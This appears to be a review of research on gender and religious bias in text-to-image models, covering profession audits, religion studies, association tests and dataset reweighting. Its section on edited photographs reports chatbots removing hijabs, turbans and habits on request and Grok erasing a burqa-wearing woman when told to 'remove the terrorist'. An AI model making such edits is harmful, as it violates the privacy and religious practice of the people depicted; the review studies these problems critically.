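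In *T2IBias*, Sufian, Distante and colleagues (2025) tested four of the same models, or close versions of them, and Kandinsky 3.0. They made 100 images for each of ten professions with the prompt "A photo of a" followed by the job. Nine people of different ages and ethnic backgrounds labelled the images by majority vote. Caregivers and nurses were all women in four models and nearly all women in Stable Diffusion XL. Chief executives were all men in Qwen-Image and Kandinsky.

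Qwen-Image, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in August 2025, gave highly uniform results in both studies. Sufian and colleagues found that 95 to 99% of the people it generated looked East Asian in every profession except politician, while 98% of the politicians looked white. In the hospital study, nearly all the surgeons, cardiologists and hospital directors it generated were men, whatever the wording of the prompt.

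The two studies' results differ more for FLUX.1-dev. In the hospital study, 80% of the directors it generated were women, but in the other study, only 3% of the chief executives were. These are different jobs, so both results may be correct, but the wording of the prompts could also matter. One study's prompts used the word "portrait" with several words about image quality, and the other's used "photo". Neither study compared the two wordings, and the only job they share is nurse, for which the model generated only women in both. It is therefore too early to say that FLUX.1-dev favours women.

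### When the setting changes

*ContextBias* (Kolli, Emami and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a role's visual associations weaken when the person is somewhere unrelated to the job. The prompts covered 92 roles in three conditions: the role alone, the role with a related place and activity, and the role with an unrelated place and activity. For example, a doctor might examine a patient in one image and exercise in a park in another. FLUX.1, Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen-Image generated 66,240 images, and the language model GPT-5-mini recorded 30 kinds of visible detail in each.

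The unrelated setting barely affected gender in the roles the researchers highlight. For dancers, nurses, carpenters and mechanics, the gender share differed by at most 8 percentage points between the three conditions in any model. In all four models, about 99% of nurses were women and at least 94% of mechanics were men. GPT-5-mini might have based its gender labels on the job, but they mostly agreed with those of three human annotators who checked 1,200 images (Cohen's kappa 0.82).

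However, Kolli and colleagues chose these roles to illustrate stable associations. The examples show that strong stereotypes can persist when the setting changes, but not how many of the 92 roles follow this pattern. The setting might have more effect on roles with a more even gender split.

The researchers also measured how concentrated all the recorded details were, using 1 minus the normalised entropy, so a score of 1 means only one option appears. The average score rose from 0.452 without a setting to 0.499 in unrelated settings when they pooled all the roles, but fell from 0.724 to 0.694 when they scored each role separately and then averaged the results.

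The two calculations can give opposite results for the same images. If a model draws equal numbers of nurses and mechanics, with every nurse a woman and every mechanic a man, gender has a concentration of 1 within each role but 0 in the pooled images. If only the pooled figure rises, different roles have come to look more alike, but each role has not become more stereotyped. The largest rise was in details of the scene, such as its colours and mood, so the overall increase is weak evidence about gender.

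Kolli and colleagues also report that 93% of the links between roles and details were stable when they reworded the prompts. They used paraphrases and swapped one place or activity for another, but didn't add adjectives about appearance, so this result may not conflict with the large effect of "beautiful" in the hospital study. The average detail also appeared in only about 1% of the images, and a statistical test will rarely detect a change in something so uncommon.

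### A commercial model that leans towards women

Developers can change a commercial product's output without retraining the image model. The researchers who audited ten occupations also tested DALL-E and found it substantially biased despite OpenAI's safeguards, according to Stanford HAI's *Demographic Stereotypes in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023). Later results for DALL-E 3 look quite different.

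Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, generated 50 images of each of 30 professions and roles with DALL-E 3, Meta's Emu, and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Cascade. Women were the majority in DALL-E 3's images for 28 of the 30. The other models mostly favoured men in high-status jobs.

| Prompt | Women, DALL-E 3 | Women, Emu | Women, Stable Diffusion XL | Women, Stable Cascade |
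|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 82% | 18% | 2% | 0% |
| Chief executive | 78% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Scientist | 76% | 32% | 4% | 0% |

Hammad and Sowah found that OpenAI's system rewrote their prompts before making the images. In one case, "A Doctor" became a long description of a South Asian woman in a clinic. This rewriting probably explains much of the lean towards women in the images.

Studies of DALL-E 3 disagree on the direction of its gender bias. Hammad and Sowah cite work at Charles Sturt University in Australia in which women made up only 29.7% of the medical students and pharmacists in the generated images. They suggest that OpenAI changed the system between the two studies. The studies also used different prompts. Even so, an audit of a commercial product can go out of date whenever the company changes the product's hidden instructions.

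Hammad and Sowah describe Emu as more balanced than the other models. This was true for some jobs, such as scientist, but 98% of the chief executives it depicted were men. They used Emu through WhatsApp, where it seemed to respond to information about the user. When they used a Pakistani phone number to request images of a politician, 86% of the images contained a Pakistani flag. The same prompt could therefore produce different people for users elsewhere, so a single gender figure may not hold for all users.

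### Are newer models fairer?

Two studies appear to disagree about whether text-to-image models are becoming less biased. In *Exploring Bias in Over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) tested 103 models released between August 2022 and December 2024. They conclude that general-purpose models, which they call foundation models, are becoming less biased, while models that hobbyists tune for art or anime are becoming more biased. Gupta and Brown tested four versions of Stable Diffusion, using 20 occupations and five prompt wordings, and found no steady improvement across versions.

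The disagreement is mostly about the word "bias". Vice and colleagues prompted each model for 100 random objects, made three images of each and did not count men and women. Their score combines three quantities:

$$B = -[\ln D + \ln(1 - H) + \ln(1 - M)]$$

$D$ is higher when unrequested objects appear about equally often than when a few keep recurring. $H$ is the mismatch between objects in the prompt and in an automatic caption of the image, and $M$ is the share of images in which a classifier fails to recognise the requested object. A lower $B$ means less bias. If someone asks for an apple and gets an apple on a tree, the tree counts as bias.

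A model can improve on this score by following prompts more closely. That doesn't help with a neutral prompt such as "a photo of an engineer", because the prompt doesn't specify a gender. The next table compares the two studies. Lower numbers are better in the last two columns.

| Stable Diffusion version | Men, 20 occupations | Average distance from an even split | General bias score $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
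| 1.4 | – | – | −1.64 |
| 1.5 | 77.0% | 28.9 points | – |
| 2.1 | 77.3% | 31.5 points | −1.69 |
| XL | 81.0% | 32.5 points | −1.45 |
| 3 Medium | 70.1% | 29.1 points | – |
| 3.5 Large | – | – | −1.77 |

Stable Diffusion XL does worse than both older and newer versions in each study. Vice and colleagues classify it as a photo-realism model, so they leave it out of their trend for foundation models. This makes the trend from version 1.4 to 3.5 look smoother than it was for someone who upgraded at each release.

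Gupta and Brown report that women are underrepresented by 20 to 46 percentage points on average, but this range combines two different averages. Across all 20 occupations, women's share of the images is below their share of the US workforce by an average of 20.4 points in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and up to 31.2 points in Stable Diffusion XL. The 46-point figure is Stable Diffusion XL's average for only the ten occupations they class as historically female.

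Even within this study, the result depends on the measure. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium has the lowest share of men, but its average distance from an even split is about the same as version 1.5's. It shows more women in jobs that women mostly hold, such as teaching and social work. In the ten jobs the researchers class as historically male, their figures imply that women make up about 5% of its images, compared with 6% in version 1.5 and 20% in the workforce. Men make up 98% of its pilots, up from 80–88% in earlier versions.

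Some of the counts are also doubtful. Gupta and Brown report that 40% of the nurses from Stable Diffusion XL were men, but in the hospital study and at least three others that tested this model, nearly all were women. Gupta and Brown also report that only 22% of social workers from version 1.5 were women, whereas Bloomberg's reporters found that darker-skinned women alone made up most of Stable Diffusion's social workers. DeepFace, the program that labelled their images, may have mistaken many women for men.

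Gupta and Brown ran all four Stable Diffusion versions at 512 by 512 pixels, but Stable Diffusion XL normally works at 1,024 by 1,024, so the smaller size may have distorted its faces and affected the results. They checked 50 random images by hand, but these probably included only two or three nurses, too few to reveal a problem with that job. The counts for male-dominated jobs are consistent with the other audits. The claim that 57.6% of people in historically female jobs were men is much less certain, as is the four-point difference by which XL did worse than version 1.5.

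Sufian and colleagues even rank Stable Diffusion XL first for gender balance among their five models. Their ranking doesn't overturn the result, because they compared it with different models and don't define a score for the ranking. But it shows how much a model's rank depends on the prompts and the other models compared.

Gupta and Brown also argue that newer versions of Stable Diffusion are more sensitive to wording. The standard deviation of the share of men across their five wordings rose from 9.6 points in version 1.5 to 13.3 in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. But they generated only 20 images per job for each wording, and chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 11 points for an evenly split job. Because Stable Diffusion 3 Medium has more jobs near an even split, some of the increase may be noise.

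The hospital study provides better evidence against steady progress because it used larger images, all labelled by eye. HunyuanImage 2.1, which Tencent released in September 2025, then ranked first among openly available models in a public vote on image quality. In the plain portraits, all 100 of its paramedics were men, compared with 82 for Stable Diffusion XL, which is two years older. FLUX.1-dev, from 2024, mostly drew paramedics as women. These results suggest that newer models and those with better image quality do not reliably produce a more even split between men and women.

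### Effects on viewers

In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki tested whether skewed images change what people believe. They first found that 65% of 10,000 images Stable Diffusion XL produced for the prompt "a photo of a person" showed men. They then ran four survey experiments with US residents whose first language was English, and preregistered them by filing their plan before collecting the data.

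In the gender experiment, each participant saw six pictures of accountants, mathematical scientists or tailors. Some saw six men, generated by Stable Diffusion XL. Others saw three men and three women, generated by a version of the model that the researchers had fine-tuned for balance. Some participants read that AI had made the pictures, and others read that an artist had made them. Participants noted the age, gender and race of each person pictured, then estimated what percentage of people in that profession in the United States are men. A separate group of 135 people gave an estimate without seeing any pictures.

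People who saw pictures of only men gave higher estimates than the group that saw no pictures, while people who saw the balanced set gave lower estimates than that group. The other experiments asked about white people in three professions, beards among Middle Eastern men and head coverings among Middle Eastern women. More varied pictures lowered the estimates in all these experiments. Uniform pictures raised the estimates for beards and head coverings, but the all-white set had no significant effect on the estimated share of white people.

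The researchers planned the experiment to detect a medium effect, a difference of half a standard deviation between groups (Cohen's *d* of 0.5). They found no significant difference between participants who believed the pictures came from AI and those who believed an artist had made them. This suggests that labelling images as AI-generated won't remove their influence, though the experiment could have missed a small effect.

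Random assignment is good evidence that the pictures caused the differences, and the direction of the effect matches Guilbeault and colleagues' experiment with Google searches. But the design probably made a strong effect more likely. Participants had to record the gender of every person just before they estimated the gender split, and some may have taken the six pictures as a hint about the answer. A set with no women is also more extreme than some real output. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that 12 of 100 headshots of a "financial manager" made with Stable Diffusion 2.1 showed women.

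The outcome, participants' estimates of the share of men in a profession, is also narrower than the word "bias" suggests. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki count a lower estimate as less bias, but a lower estimate can be less accurate. Estimating a profession's make-up is different from deciding whom to hire or which career to choose. Participants gave their estimates straight after seeing the pictures, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect lasts, or builds up in people who see such images every day.

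## How religious bias is measured and what has been found

Most portraits give no sign of the person's religion, so researchers have looked for specific problems rather than counting how often each religion appears. A model may attach a religion to a negative description, leave some religions out while treating another as the default, or mishandle religious dress when it edits a photograph. Only a few studies cover each problem, and the evidence on edited photographs comes mainly from news reports.

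### Negative descriptions

In *Religious Bias Landscape in Language and Text-to-Image Models*, Abrar and colleagues (2025) asked DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 3 for images of religious people who matched four negative descriptions. They classed an output as biased if it explicitly referred to a particular religion and as unbiased otherwise, so DALL-E 3's refusals to make an image counted as unbiased.

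| Description | Biased, DALL-E 3 | Biased, Stable Diffusion 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorist | 18% | 78% |
| Violent person | 28% | 36% |
| Disrespectful of women | 34% | 54% |
| Selfish | 31% | 44% |

According to the paper's main text, the researchers generated images until they had 50 biased ones for each description and model, but the appendix describes 50 images per description in total. The main text fits the results better, because a reported rate of 31% would mean 15.5 of 50 images. By that account, the researchers would have needed about 280 attempts to get 50 biased images of terrorists from DALL-E 3 (an 18% rate) and about 64 from Stable Diffusion 3 (78%). Either way, the gap between 18% and 78% is far too large to be chance, but the gap between 28% and 36% for violent people could be.

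The religion depicted depended on the description. DALL-E 3 depicted Muslims more often than any other group for "religious terrorist", but mostly Christians for a violent religious person. Abrar and colleagues also found more Christians than members of other religions in images of selfish people and of people disrespectful of women. Hindus, Sikhs and Buddhists appeared less often. They were most common in DALL-E 3's biased images of violent people, where they made up 12%, 12% and 6% respectively.

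The same researchers gave nine language models 100 sentences with a missing word, such as "The terrorist's religion is ___." Eight of the nine gave biased answers about Islam more often than about any other religion. Image models may differ because they tend to add Christian symbols for the word "religious" whatever else the prompt contains, which would make Christians common under every description.

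The researchers tested a remedy by putting a corrective sentence, "Religion does not drive terrorism", before the request for a religious terrorist. DALL-E 3 then refused every time, even when they repeated the prompt up to five times. Stable Diffusion 3 produced a smaller share of biased images, but the researchers don't report the new figure. It often made pictures of text with no person in them, which count as unbiased under the study's definition but don't show that the model has stopped linking terrorism with a religion. In the language models, corrective sentences reduced the share of biased outputs from 46% to 23% in BERT and from 63% to 34% in DistilBERT.

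The percentages in the table are hard to interpret as bias. Every prompt contains the word "religious", so a model that adds a cross or a prayer cap is following the prompt. It matters more whether a negative word changes which religion appears, and testing that requires a neutral or positive prompt for comparison. Suppose "a religious person" produces 75% Christians and "a selfish religious person" produces 70%. Most of the selfish people would be Christians, even though adding "selfish" slightly reduced their share. Abrar and colleagues report no such comparison for images, so their results can't distinguish a negative association with Christians from a general tendency to draw them.

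Counting refusals as unbiased can also hide how often the images a model does produce are biased. If DALL-E 3 refused 75 of every 100 requests for a religious terrorist and produced biased images for 18 of the other 25, its measured bias rate would be 18%, but 72% of its images would be biased, close to Stable Diffusion 3's 78%. The researchers credit DALL-E 3's lower scores to its filter but don't report how often it refused, so the model behind the filter may be just as biased as Stable Diffusion 3. Some of the DALL-E 3 images also came from different requests than the Stable Diffusion 3 images, which further weakens the comparison.

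The labels are uncertain too. The researchers labelled religion from visible markers and also had the model state the person's religion in a description. One Stable Diffusion 3 image of a "religious terrorist" combined traditional Middle Eastern clothes, a Christian cross and a weapon, so no single religion fits it. A stated religion would settle such cases but could introduce a new bias if the model describes ambiguous people as Muslim. Three annotators agreed almost perfectly on which of the language models' sentence completions were biased, but the researchers report no agreement score for the images.

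In *Hidden Bias in the Machine*, Porikli and Porikli (2025) provide part of the missing comparison, though they labelled perceived ethnicity rather than religion. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a FLUX.1 model to generate photos of a "religious" person and a "terrorist" person.

| Prompt | Middle Eastern, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | White, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Middle Eastern, FLUX.1 | White, FLUX.1 |
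|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious person | 30% | 66% | 20% | 80% |
| Terrorist person | 98% | 0% | 67% | 33% |

People who look Middle Eastern are a minority of those both models generate for "religious" but a majority for "terrorist". The paper's text puts both models above 90% for "terrorist", but its table gives 67% for FLUX.1. The result is consistent with the LAION-400M dataset, where people perceived as Middle Eastern appear alongside crime-related words about three times as often as expected. However, it is only indirect evidence of bias concerning Islam, and a weapon or headscarf in the picture may have influenced how the labellers judged the face.

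Religious markers can appear even when the prompt mentions neither religion nor anything negative. AlgorithmWatch's *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases* reports that image generators put headscarves on some women politicians based only on their names. For some names, they also produced people who looked angry and close to violence. In a test described in Get the Trolls Out!'s *The Impact of AI-Generated Content on Religious Stereotypes and Discrimination*, a prompt about migrants crossing the border into Europe produced several images that included women in hijabs. This test doesn't establish a skew, because some migrants do wear headscarves and it gives neither a count nor a reference distribution to compare it with.

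### Association tests

An association test avoids refusals and leading prompts because the model doesn't generate anything. Krojer, Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2023), in *Are Diffusion Models Vision-And-Language Reasoners?*, used Stable Diffusion to score how well existing pictures match particular words. They added noise to a picture and measured the model's error in predicting that noise, once with the word as the prompt and once with an empty prompt. If the word reduces the error, the model associates it with the picture. The score for picture $x$ and word $w$, averaged over samples of noise, is:

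$$\sigma(x, w) = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \varnothing) \rVert^2 - \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, w) \rVert^2\right]$$

The pictures came from an existing dataset with a set for each religious group. The words formed a pleasant set $A$, including "joy" and "trust", and an unpleasant set $B$, including "corrupt" and "vulgar". For each picture, the researchers subtracted the average score for the unpleasant words from the average score for the pleasant ones:

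$$\psi(x) = \underset{a \in A}{\text{mean}}\ \sigma(x, a) - \underset{b \in B}{\text{mean}}\ \sigma(x, b)$$

They then compared two groups of pictures, $X$ and $Y$, using an effect size:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in X}\, \psi(x) - \text{mean}_{y \in Y}\, \psi(y)}{\text{stdev}_{i \in X \cup Y}\, \psi(i)}$$

Dividing by the standard deviation puts the comparisons on one scale. If $\psi$ averages 0.3 for pictures of Christians and 0.1 for pictures of Muslims, with a standard deviation of 0.2 across both sets, $d$ is 1. When the two sets are the same size, $d$ can't exceed 2. A positive value means the model associates the first group more strongly with pleasant words. The researchers ran the same test on CLIP, with cosine similarity as the score.

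| Groups compared | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | CLIP (RN50x64) | CLIP (ViT-B/32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian and Muslim | 1.06 | 0.94 | 1.55 | 1.71 |
| Christian and Jewish | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.54 | 1.69 |
| Hindu and Muslim | 1.21 | 0.86 | 1.48 | 1.65 |
| Jewish and Muslim | 0.03 | −0.15 | 0.23 | 0.48 |

All of these effects are statistically significant at the 1% level except the two for Jewish and Muslim pictures in Stable Diffusion. Both versions of Stable Diffusion therefore associate pictures of Christians with pleasant words more strongly than pictures of Muslims or Jews. This is the only result here that quantifies bias against Jews. The effects are larger in CLIP, which supplies Stable Diffusion 1.5's text encoder.

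Krojer and colleagues conclude that version 2.1 is less biased than 1.5, because the average effect size across religion, nationality and sexual orientation fell from 0.79 to 0.65. Within religion, the gap between Hindus and Muslims shrank by more than a quarter, but the gap between Christians and Jews hardly changed. The researchers also note that Luccioni and colleagues, using a different method, found the opposite trend between versions 1.4 and 2.0.

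The result depends on the pictures as well as the model. If the pictures of Muslims contained fewer smiles or more street protests than the pictures of Christians, a model could match them with unpleasant words for reasons unrelated to Islam. The test also doesn't measure what the model will draw. The newer Stable Diffusion XL did worse than version 2.1 on nearly all of the paper's picture-matching tasks, and the researchers acknowledge that their method may not measure every ability an image generator has. The effect sizes are good evidence that the model treats the sets of pictures differently, but they can't be used to predict how often Muslims will look threatening in the pictures it generates.

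### Christianity as the default

A model can favour a religion without insulting any other, by treating it as the normal case. Alfano, Abedin and colleagues (2024), in *Now you see me, now you don't*, call this exnomination, a term from the French theorist Roland Barthes. The dominant group goes unnamed, so its members are seen simply as people, while everyone else is seen as a member of a group. For example, a newspaper exnominates non-Muslim killers if it mentions a killer's religion only when he is Muslim.

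The researchers registered their hypothesis in advance: Christians would be recognisable more often than members of other religions. They tested DALL-E mini, a small open version of OpenAI's DALL-E that is now called Craiyon. They combined five adjectives with twelve nouns, such as "person", "women" and "child", and made ten images for each of the 60 prompts in August 2022. Three of the researchers labelled the religion in each image from clothes, symbols and setting. For example, they counted a robe as Muslim in front of a mosque but not against a plain background. The next table gives the results by adjective.

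| Adjective | Christian | Muslim | Hindu | Buddhist | No clear religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holy | 73% | 8% | 9% | 0% | 10% |
| Religious | 32% | 22% | 6% | 6% | 36% |
| Spiritual | 7% | 0% | 9% | 41% | 44% |
| Pious | 7% | 2% | 2% | 9% | 81% |
| Devout | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 93% |

Alfano and colleagues consider their hypothesis partly supported, and the support comes mostly from the word "holy". Averaged over all five adjectives, about 25% of the images were recognisably Christian and 11% Buddhist. Without "holy", the figures are 13% and 14%. In English, "holy" occurs in many Christian phrases, so the model may have learned to associate Christianity with that word rather than with religion in general.

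The effective sample is also smaller than 600, because the ten images for a prompt were usually alike. Every image for "holy man" showed a Hindu, every image for "holy men" showed Christians, and 90% of the images for "holy people" showed Muslims. Making a noun plural could change the religion completely, so each religion's share of the images depends heavily on the list of nouns.

The researchers describe Muslims as the least recognisable group on average, but Hindus are slightly lower in their tables, at about 5% compared with 6%. Muslims are less visible than Hindus relative to their numbers, since Islam is the world's second-largest religion. The study had no category for Jews or Sikhs, so it can't show whether the model left them out or the labellers put them under "no clear religion".

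Even religions that appear often can be caricatured. Many of the "spiritual" images showed a figure in the lotus position, often in neon colours and sometimes with glowing chakras. The labellers often disagreed about whether these images were Hindu, Buddhist or neither, and their agreement for "spiritual" was only moderate (a kappa of 0.45, compared with 0.91 for "devout"). Alfano and colleagues suspect that the model learned this style from inspirational memes. They think such images show a Western idea of these religions instead of the way people practise them.

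Many of the images for "devout" and "pious" seemed to show pop groups or members of fraternities and sororities. The researchers suggest that the words were rare in the training captions, so the model may have relied on related ones such as "devoted", which often describes fans. This explanation is speculative, but the model may have misunderstood the prompt, so an image with no clear religion isn't necessarily evidence of a hidden Christian default.

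Counting recognisable Christians also measures something slightly different from exnomination, in which the dominant religion goes unmarked. A cross in a picture of a holy woman marks her as Christian. The count supports part of the argument by showing that Christianity is the standard example of religion for some prompts. But for a prompt such as "a doctor", exnomination would produce people with no religious markers, which a count of markers can't detect.

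Religion is easier to label in images of buildings than in images of people. Porikli and Porikli gave Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used model, prompts about religion that named no particular faith, such as "a place of worship", and found that 83% of the images depicted Christianity. Similarly, GLIDE tends to draw churches for "a religious place". Porikli and Porikli also collected Google Images results for their prompts but report no figure for religion in those results, so it isn't clear whether Christianity is more common in the model's images than on the web.

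The models also depict religious people as elderly men by default. In the same study, 96% of Stable Diffusion 1.5's "religious" people were men and 84% were elderly. FLUX.1 produced only elderly men. A set of images could therefore include several religions but almost no women or young people.

### Religious dress in edited photographs

Many image generators can also edit uploaded photographs. The photograph already shows the religious dress, so the model doesn't have to infer what the person would wear. To tell whether a biased edit came from the model or from a hostile request, we have to look at what the user asked for.

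The best evidence of bias in a product comes from edits where nobody mentioned religious dress. Mahwish Moazzam, a legal scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, uploaded photos of women in hijabs to 25 paid services that turn casual photos into professional headshots. Moazzam (2026) reports these results in *AI algorithms have anti-Muslim biases*, a letter to the Pakistani newspaper *Dawn*. Twenty-two services removed the hijab and replaced it with generated hair. The other three gave inconsistent results, sometimes with a distorted or partial head covering.

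Practice Source's *AI Headshot Apps Removed Her Hijab*, a profile of Moazzam, gives a slightly different count. It says she tested more than 25 apps with selfies and all of them removed the hijab, though two gave mixed results. She ran the tests over about a year and repeated them several months later. Some apps asked whether to keep accessories such as glasses, but none asked about the hijab.

Moazzam suggests that the apps may have removed hijabs from professional portraits because their training data excluded or underrepresented women who wear them. The apps may also add hidden instructions for a business portrait, or preserve only the face and generate everything around it. Testing the same apps with turbans, hats and hoods would help distinguish these causes by showing whether each app removes all head coverings or only hijabs. Several of the 25 apps may also use the same underlying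 model, which would make them fewer than 25 independent tests.

In October 2026, *ChatGPT and Grok remove hijabs from images in Guardian chatbot tests* (Young, 2026) reported tests in which the user did request a change. The Guardian gave four chatbots an AI-generated picture of a woman in a hijab and asked them to remove the hijab. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok did so. Google's Gemini refused at first, saying it couldn't alter someone's appearance without consent. Anthropic's Claude has no image-editing feature, and it added in its reply that it wouldn't remove someone's hijab.

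The Guardian then asked Gemini to make the woman look more "western", and Gemini produced a picture without the hijab. This result is better evidence of a learned association than the result of the direct request, because the user never mentioned the hijab, which millions of women in Western countries wear. But the user did ask for a change of appearance, so the wording and the model's association both contributed to the result.

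The newspaper ran similar tests with a Sikh man's turban and a Catholic nun's habit. ChatGPT removed both. Gemini removed the habit, and removed the turban after another request for a more western look. The problem therefore isn't limited to Muslims, but the newspaper tried too few edits with each chatbot to show whether the chatbots treat some religions better than others.

ChatGPT and Grok both refused to remove a dress from an AI-generated woman. In its explanation, Grok called removing a hijab a "relatively straightforward clothing/hair change". ChatGPT said that removing a dress exposes the body while removing a hijab changes a head covering, but later accepted that uncovering the hair can violate a person's privacy or religious practice. A chatbot's account of its own behaviour isn't reliable evidence of its developer's rules, but the edits themselves suggest that the safeguards treat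 nudity as the main harm.

For a woman who covers her hair in public, a picture of her without the covering may be a serious violation even if she is otherwise fully dressed. Eviane Leidig of the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, an American research group, told the Guardian that such edits may not clearly break platform rules but are still harmful. bdnews24.com's *AI disrobing hijabs* (2026) also presents the results as a gap in the chatbots' safeguards.

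When a chatbot removes a hijab from a picture on direct request, the result alone doesn't show that the model associates Muslims with anything bad, because the bias may be in the user's request. The Guardian ran its tests after Julien Odoul, a French far-right politician, posted a picture of a real Muslim woman altered to remove her hijab and long-sleeved dress. Nobody has established which software altered the picture. Tenbarge reports in *Grok Is Being Used to Mock and Strip Women in Hijabs* that users have told Grok to put hijabs, saris and nuns' habits on women in photographs, or to take them off.

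Young cites a study by the Center for the Study of Organized Hate that examined 1,326 posts with AI-generated images in India. Sexualised pictures of Muslim women drew the most engagement, with 6.7 million interactions. These figures measure what people make and share, and they would be just as worrying if the model had no bias. Balancing the training data wouldn't stop people from requesting such pictures. Blocking those requests would require rules about which edits the product allows, and a rule against all such edits would also block a woman who wants to change her own photograph.

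A prompt can also make a hostile assumption about someone in a picture and require the model to choose who it is. *Grok's 'Terrorist' Test* (Rizwan, 2026) describes tests in which the Indian fact-checking organisation BOOM gave Grok pictures of two or more people and the instruction "remove the terrorist". In one picture, two women each carried a child and a gun. One wore a T-shirt and jeans, the other a burqa, and Grok removed the woman in the burqa. Given a picture of two men on a train and a similar prompt about a "potential terrorist", Grok erased the man with a beard and skull cap and left the one in saffron robes.

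The picture of the two armed women is the most informative because both showed the same evidence of violence. The user suggested that someone was a terrorist, but Grok chose the person, which is evidence that it associates Muslim dress with terrorism. In other pictures, Grok removed well-known politicians and activists, and may have relied on names and faces that often appear in news about terrorism rather than on religious dress.

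BOOM doesn't report how many pictures it tried or how often Grok made a different choice, so the examples don't give a rate. For a stronger test, researchers could take one picture of two people and swap their clothes, and also swap their positions. If Grok removed whoever wore the skull cap each time, the clothing would explain the choice. Researchers could run the same pictures with "remove the doctor" to check whether Grok removes whoever looks most distinctive. They could also count how often it removes no one, which is the only reasonable response when nothing in the picture identifies a terrorist.

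### Why gender targets do not carry over

Most corrections for gender bias aim for a target, usually an even split or the shares in the workforce, but there is no agreed target for religion. Christians made up 32% of DALL-E mini's images for "religious", almost exactly their 31% share worldwide, the figure that Alfano and colleagues use. But they made up about 48% of the images with a recognisable religion. Equal representation of the four religions in the study would require 25% each, or about 17% if Jews and Sikhs were added.

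As with gender, using national figures raises the problem of which country to choose. Religious breakdowns of particular occupations are harder to find than gender breakdowns, and the US census doesn't ask about religion. Anyone setting a target also has to account for people with no religion and decide whether to count Catholics and Protestants, or Sunnis and Shias, separately.

Even an agreed share would be difficult to check in pictures. Let $s$ be a group's share of the people in a set of images, and $m$ the proportion of that group who wear a visible marker. The share that a viewer can recognise is:

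$$v = s \times m$$

Suppose Muslims are 10% of a country's doctors and 30% of those Muslim doctors wear something that identifies them as Muslim. In a realistic set of 100 doctors, a viewer would recognise three Muslims. An auditor who compared this count with the 10% target would report that the model underrepresents Muslims. If a developer then raised the number of recognisable Muslims to ten, the set would match the target only if every Muslim doctor in it wore a marker.

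An auditor can largely ignore $m$ for gender, because it is close to 1 in conventional portraits. For religion, $m$ varies across faiths and countries, and between men and women of the same faith. A program that guessed religion from faces to avoid this problem would have to rely on ethnicity, and would label Arab Christians as Muslims.

Get the Trolls Out! ran small tests with prompts that named a religion. "A Muslim family" produced parents in traditional clothes and a father with a beard, and "a Muslim home" produced mosques. Prompts for a "typical" Jewish person mostly produced men in black-rimmed glasses and hats like those some Orthodox Jews wear, while Christian families were mostly white. The group reported no counts, and the word "typical" invites a stereotype, though a generator has few other ways to show religion in a single portrait.

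Leaving religion out of every picture would avoid these caricatures, but it would also erase people who wear religious dress, as the headshot apps did. Adding religion to prompts also differs from adding gender. Images of a doctor would show a gender anyway, so a developer who adds "woman" to half of the prompts for "a doctor" changes only which gender appears. Adding "Muslim" to a tenth of them, however, is likely to put headscarves and beards into pictures that would otherwise not have indicated the doctor's religion.

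## Changing the training data and fine-tuning the model

Developers can try to reduce bias by changing the images a model learns from, or by training the finished model further. Changes to the data made for other reasons can also affect bias. OpenAI found this in 2022, when it removed violent and sexual images from the training data of its image generator DALL-E 2.

### A filter that removed more women than men

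OpenAI trained classifiers to detect the unwanted images and set them to catch nearly all such images, even if they also caught many harmless ones. The classifiers removed about 5% of a dataset of hundreds of millions of images, and most of the removed images did not break the company's content policy.

To see how filtering affected a model, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE with the same settings, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the version trained on the full data generated more images of men than of women, and the version trained on the filtered data generated almost only men. OpenAI suggests that the original data may show women in sexual contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers may be biased themselves. Filtering reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%, which fits this explanation.

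OpenAI corrected this by giving some of the surviving pictures more influence in training. It drew equal numbers of pictures from the unfiltered and filtered datasets and trained a classifier to estimate which dataset each picture $x$ came from. The weight of a surviving picture is the ratio of the two probabilities:

$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid x)}{P(\text{filtered} \mid x)}$$

If the classifier gives a picture an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered data, its weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4. Multiplying the picture's loss by this weight during training has much the same effect as showing the model the picture four times.

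Suppose a dataset has 500 pictures of women and 500 of men, and filtering leaves 400 and 475. Weights of 500/400 = 1.25 for women and 500/475 ≈ 1.05 for men make each group count as 500 again. The classifier can find weights in the same ratio without any gender labels. Women are 50% of the unfiltered pictures and 45.7% of the filtered ones, so a typical picture of a woman gets a weight of 50/45.7 ≈ 1.09, and a typical picture of a man gets 50/54.3 ≈ 0.92. These weights are lower than 1.25 and 1.05 because the classifier is trained on equal numbers of pictures from the filtered and unfiltered datasets, but only the ratio affects the gender balance.

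OpenAI deliberately used a simple, weak classifier that works from CLIP embeddings. A very accurate classifier could learn the filter's rule and would then give every surviving picture the same weight, leaving women at 45.7% in the example. A weaker classifier picks up only the broad categories needed for the correction, such as pictures of women.

After OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered model with these weights, the model's output was much closer to the unfiltered model's on the prompts that had shown a problem. Weighting brought the frequencies of "woman" and "man" in the captions to within about 1% of their original levels. OpenAI gives no counts of men and women in the generated images, so the numerical evidence covers only the captions.

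The weights restore the shares in the original web data, even if those were unbalanced. If the 1,000 pictures had shown 300 women and 700 men, and the filter had removed the same proportion of each group as before, the same weights would restore the split of 300 women to 700 men. A model trained this way would still draw mostly men for "a ceo", as the unfiltered model did. OpenAI says fixing the bias in the original data was beyond the scope of this work.

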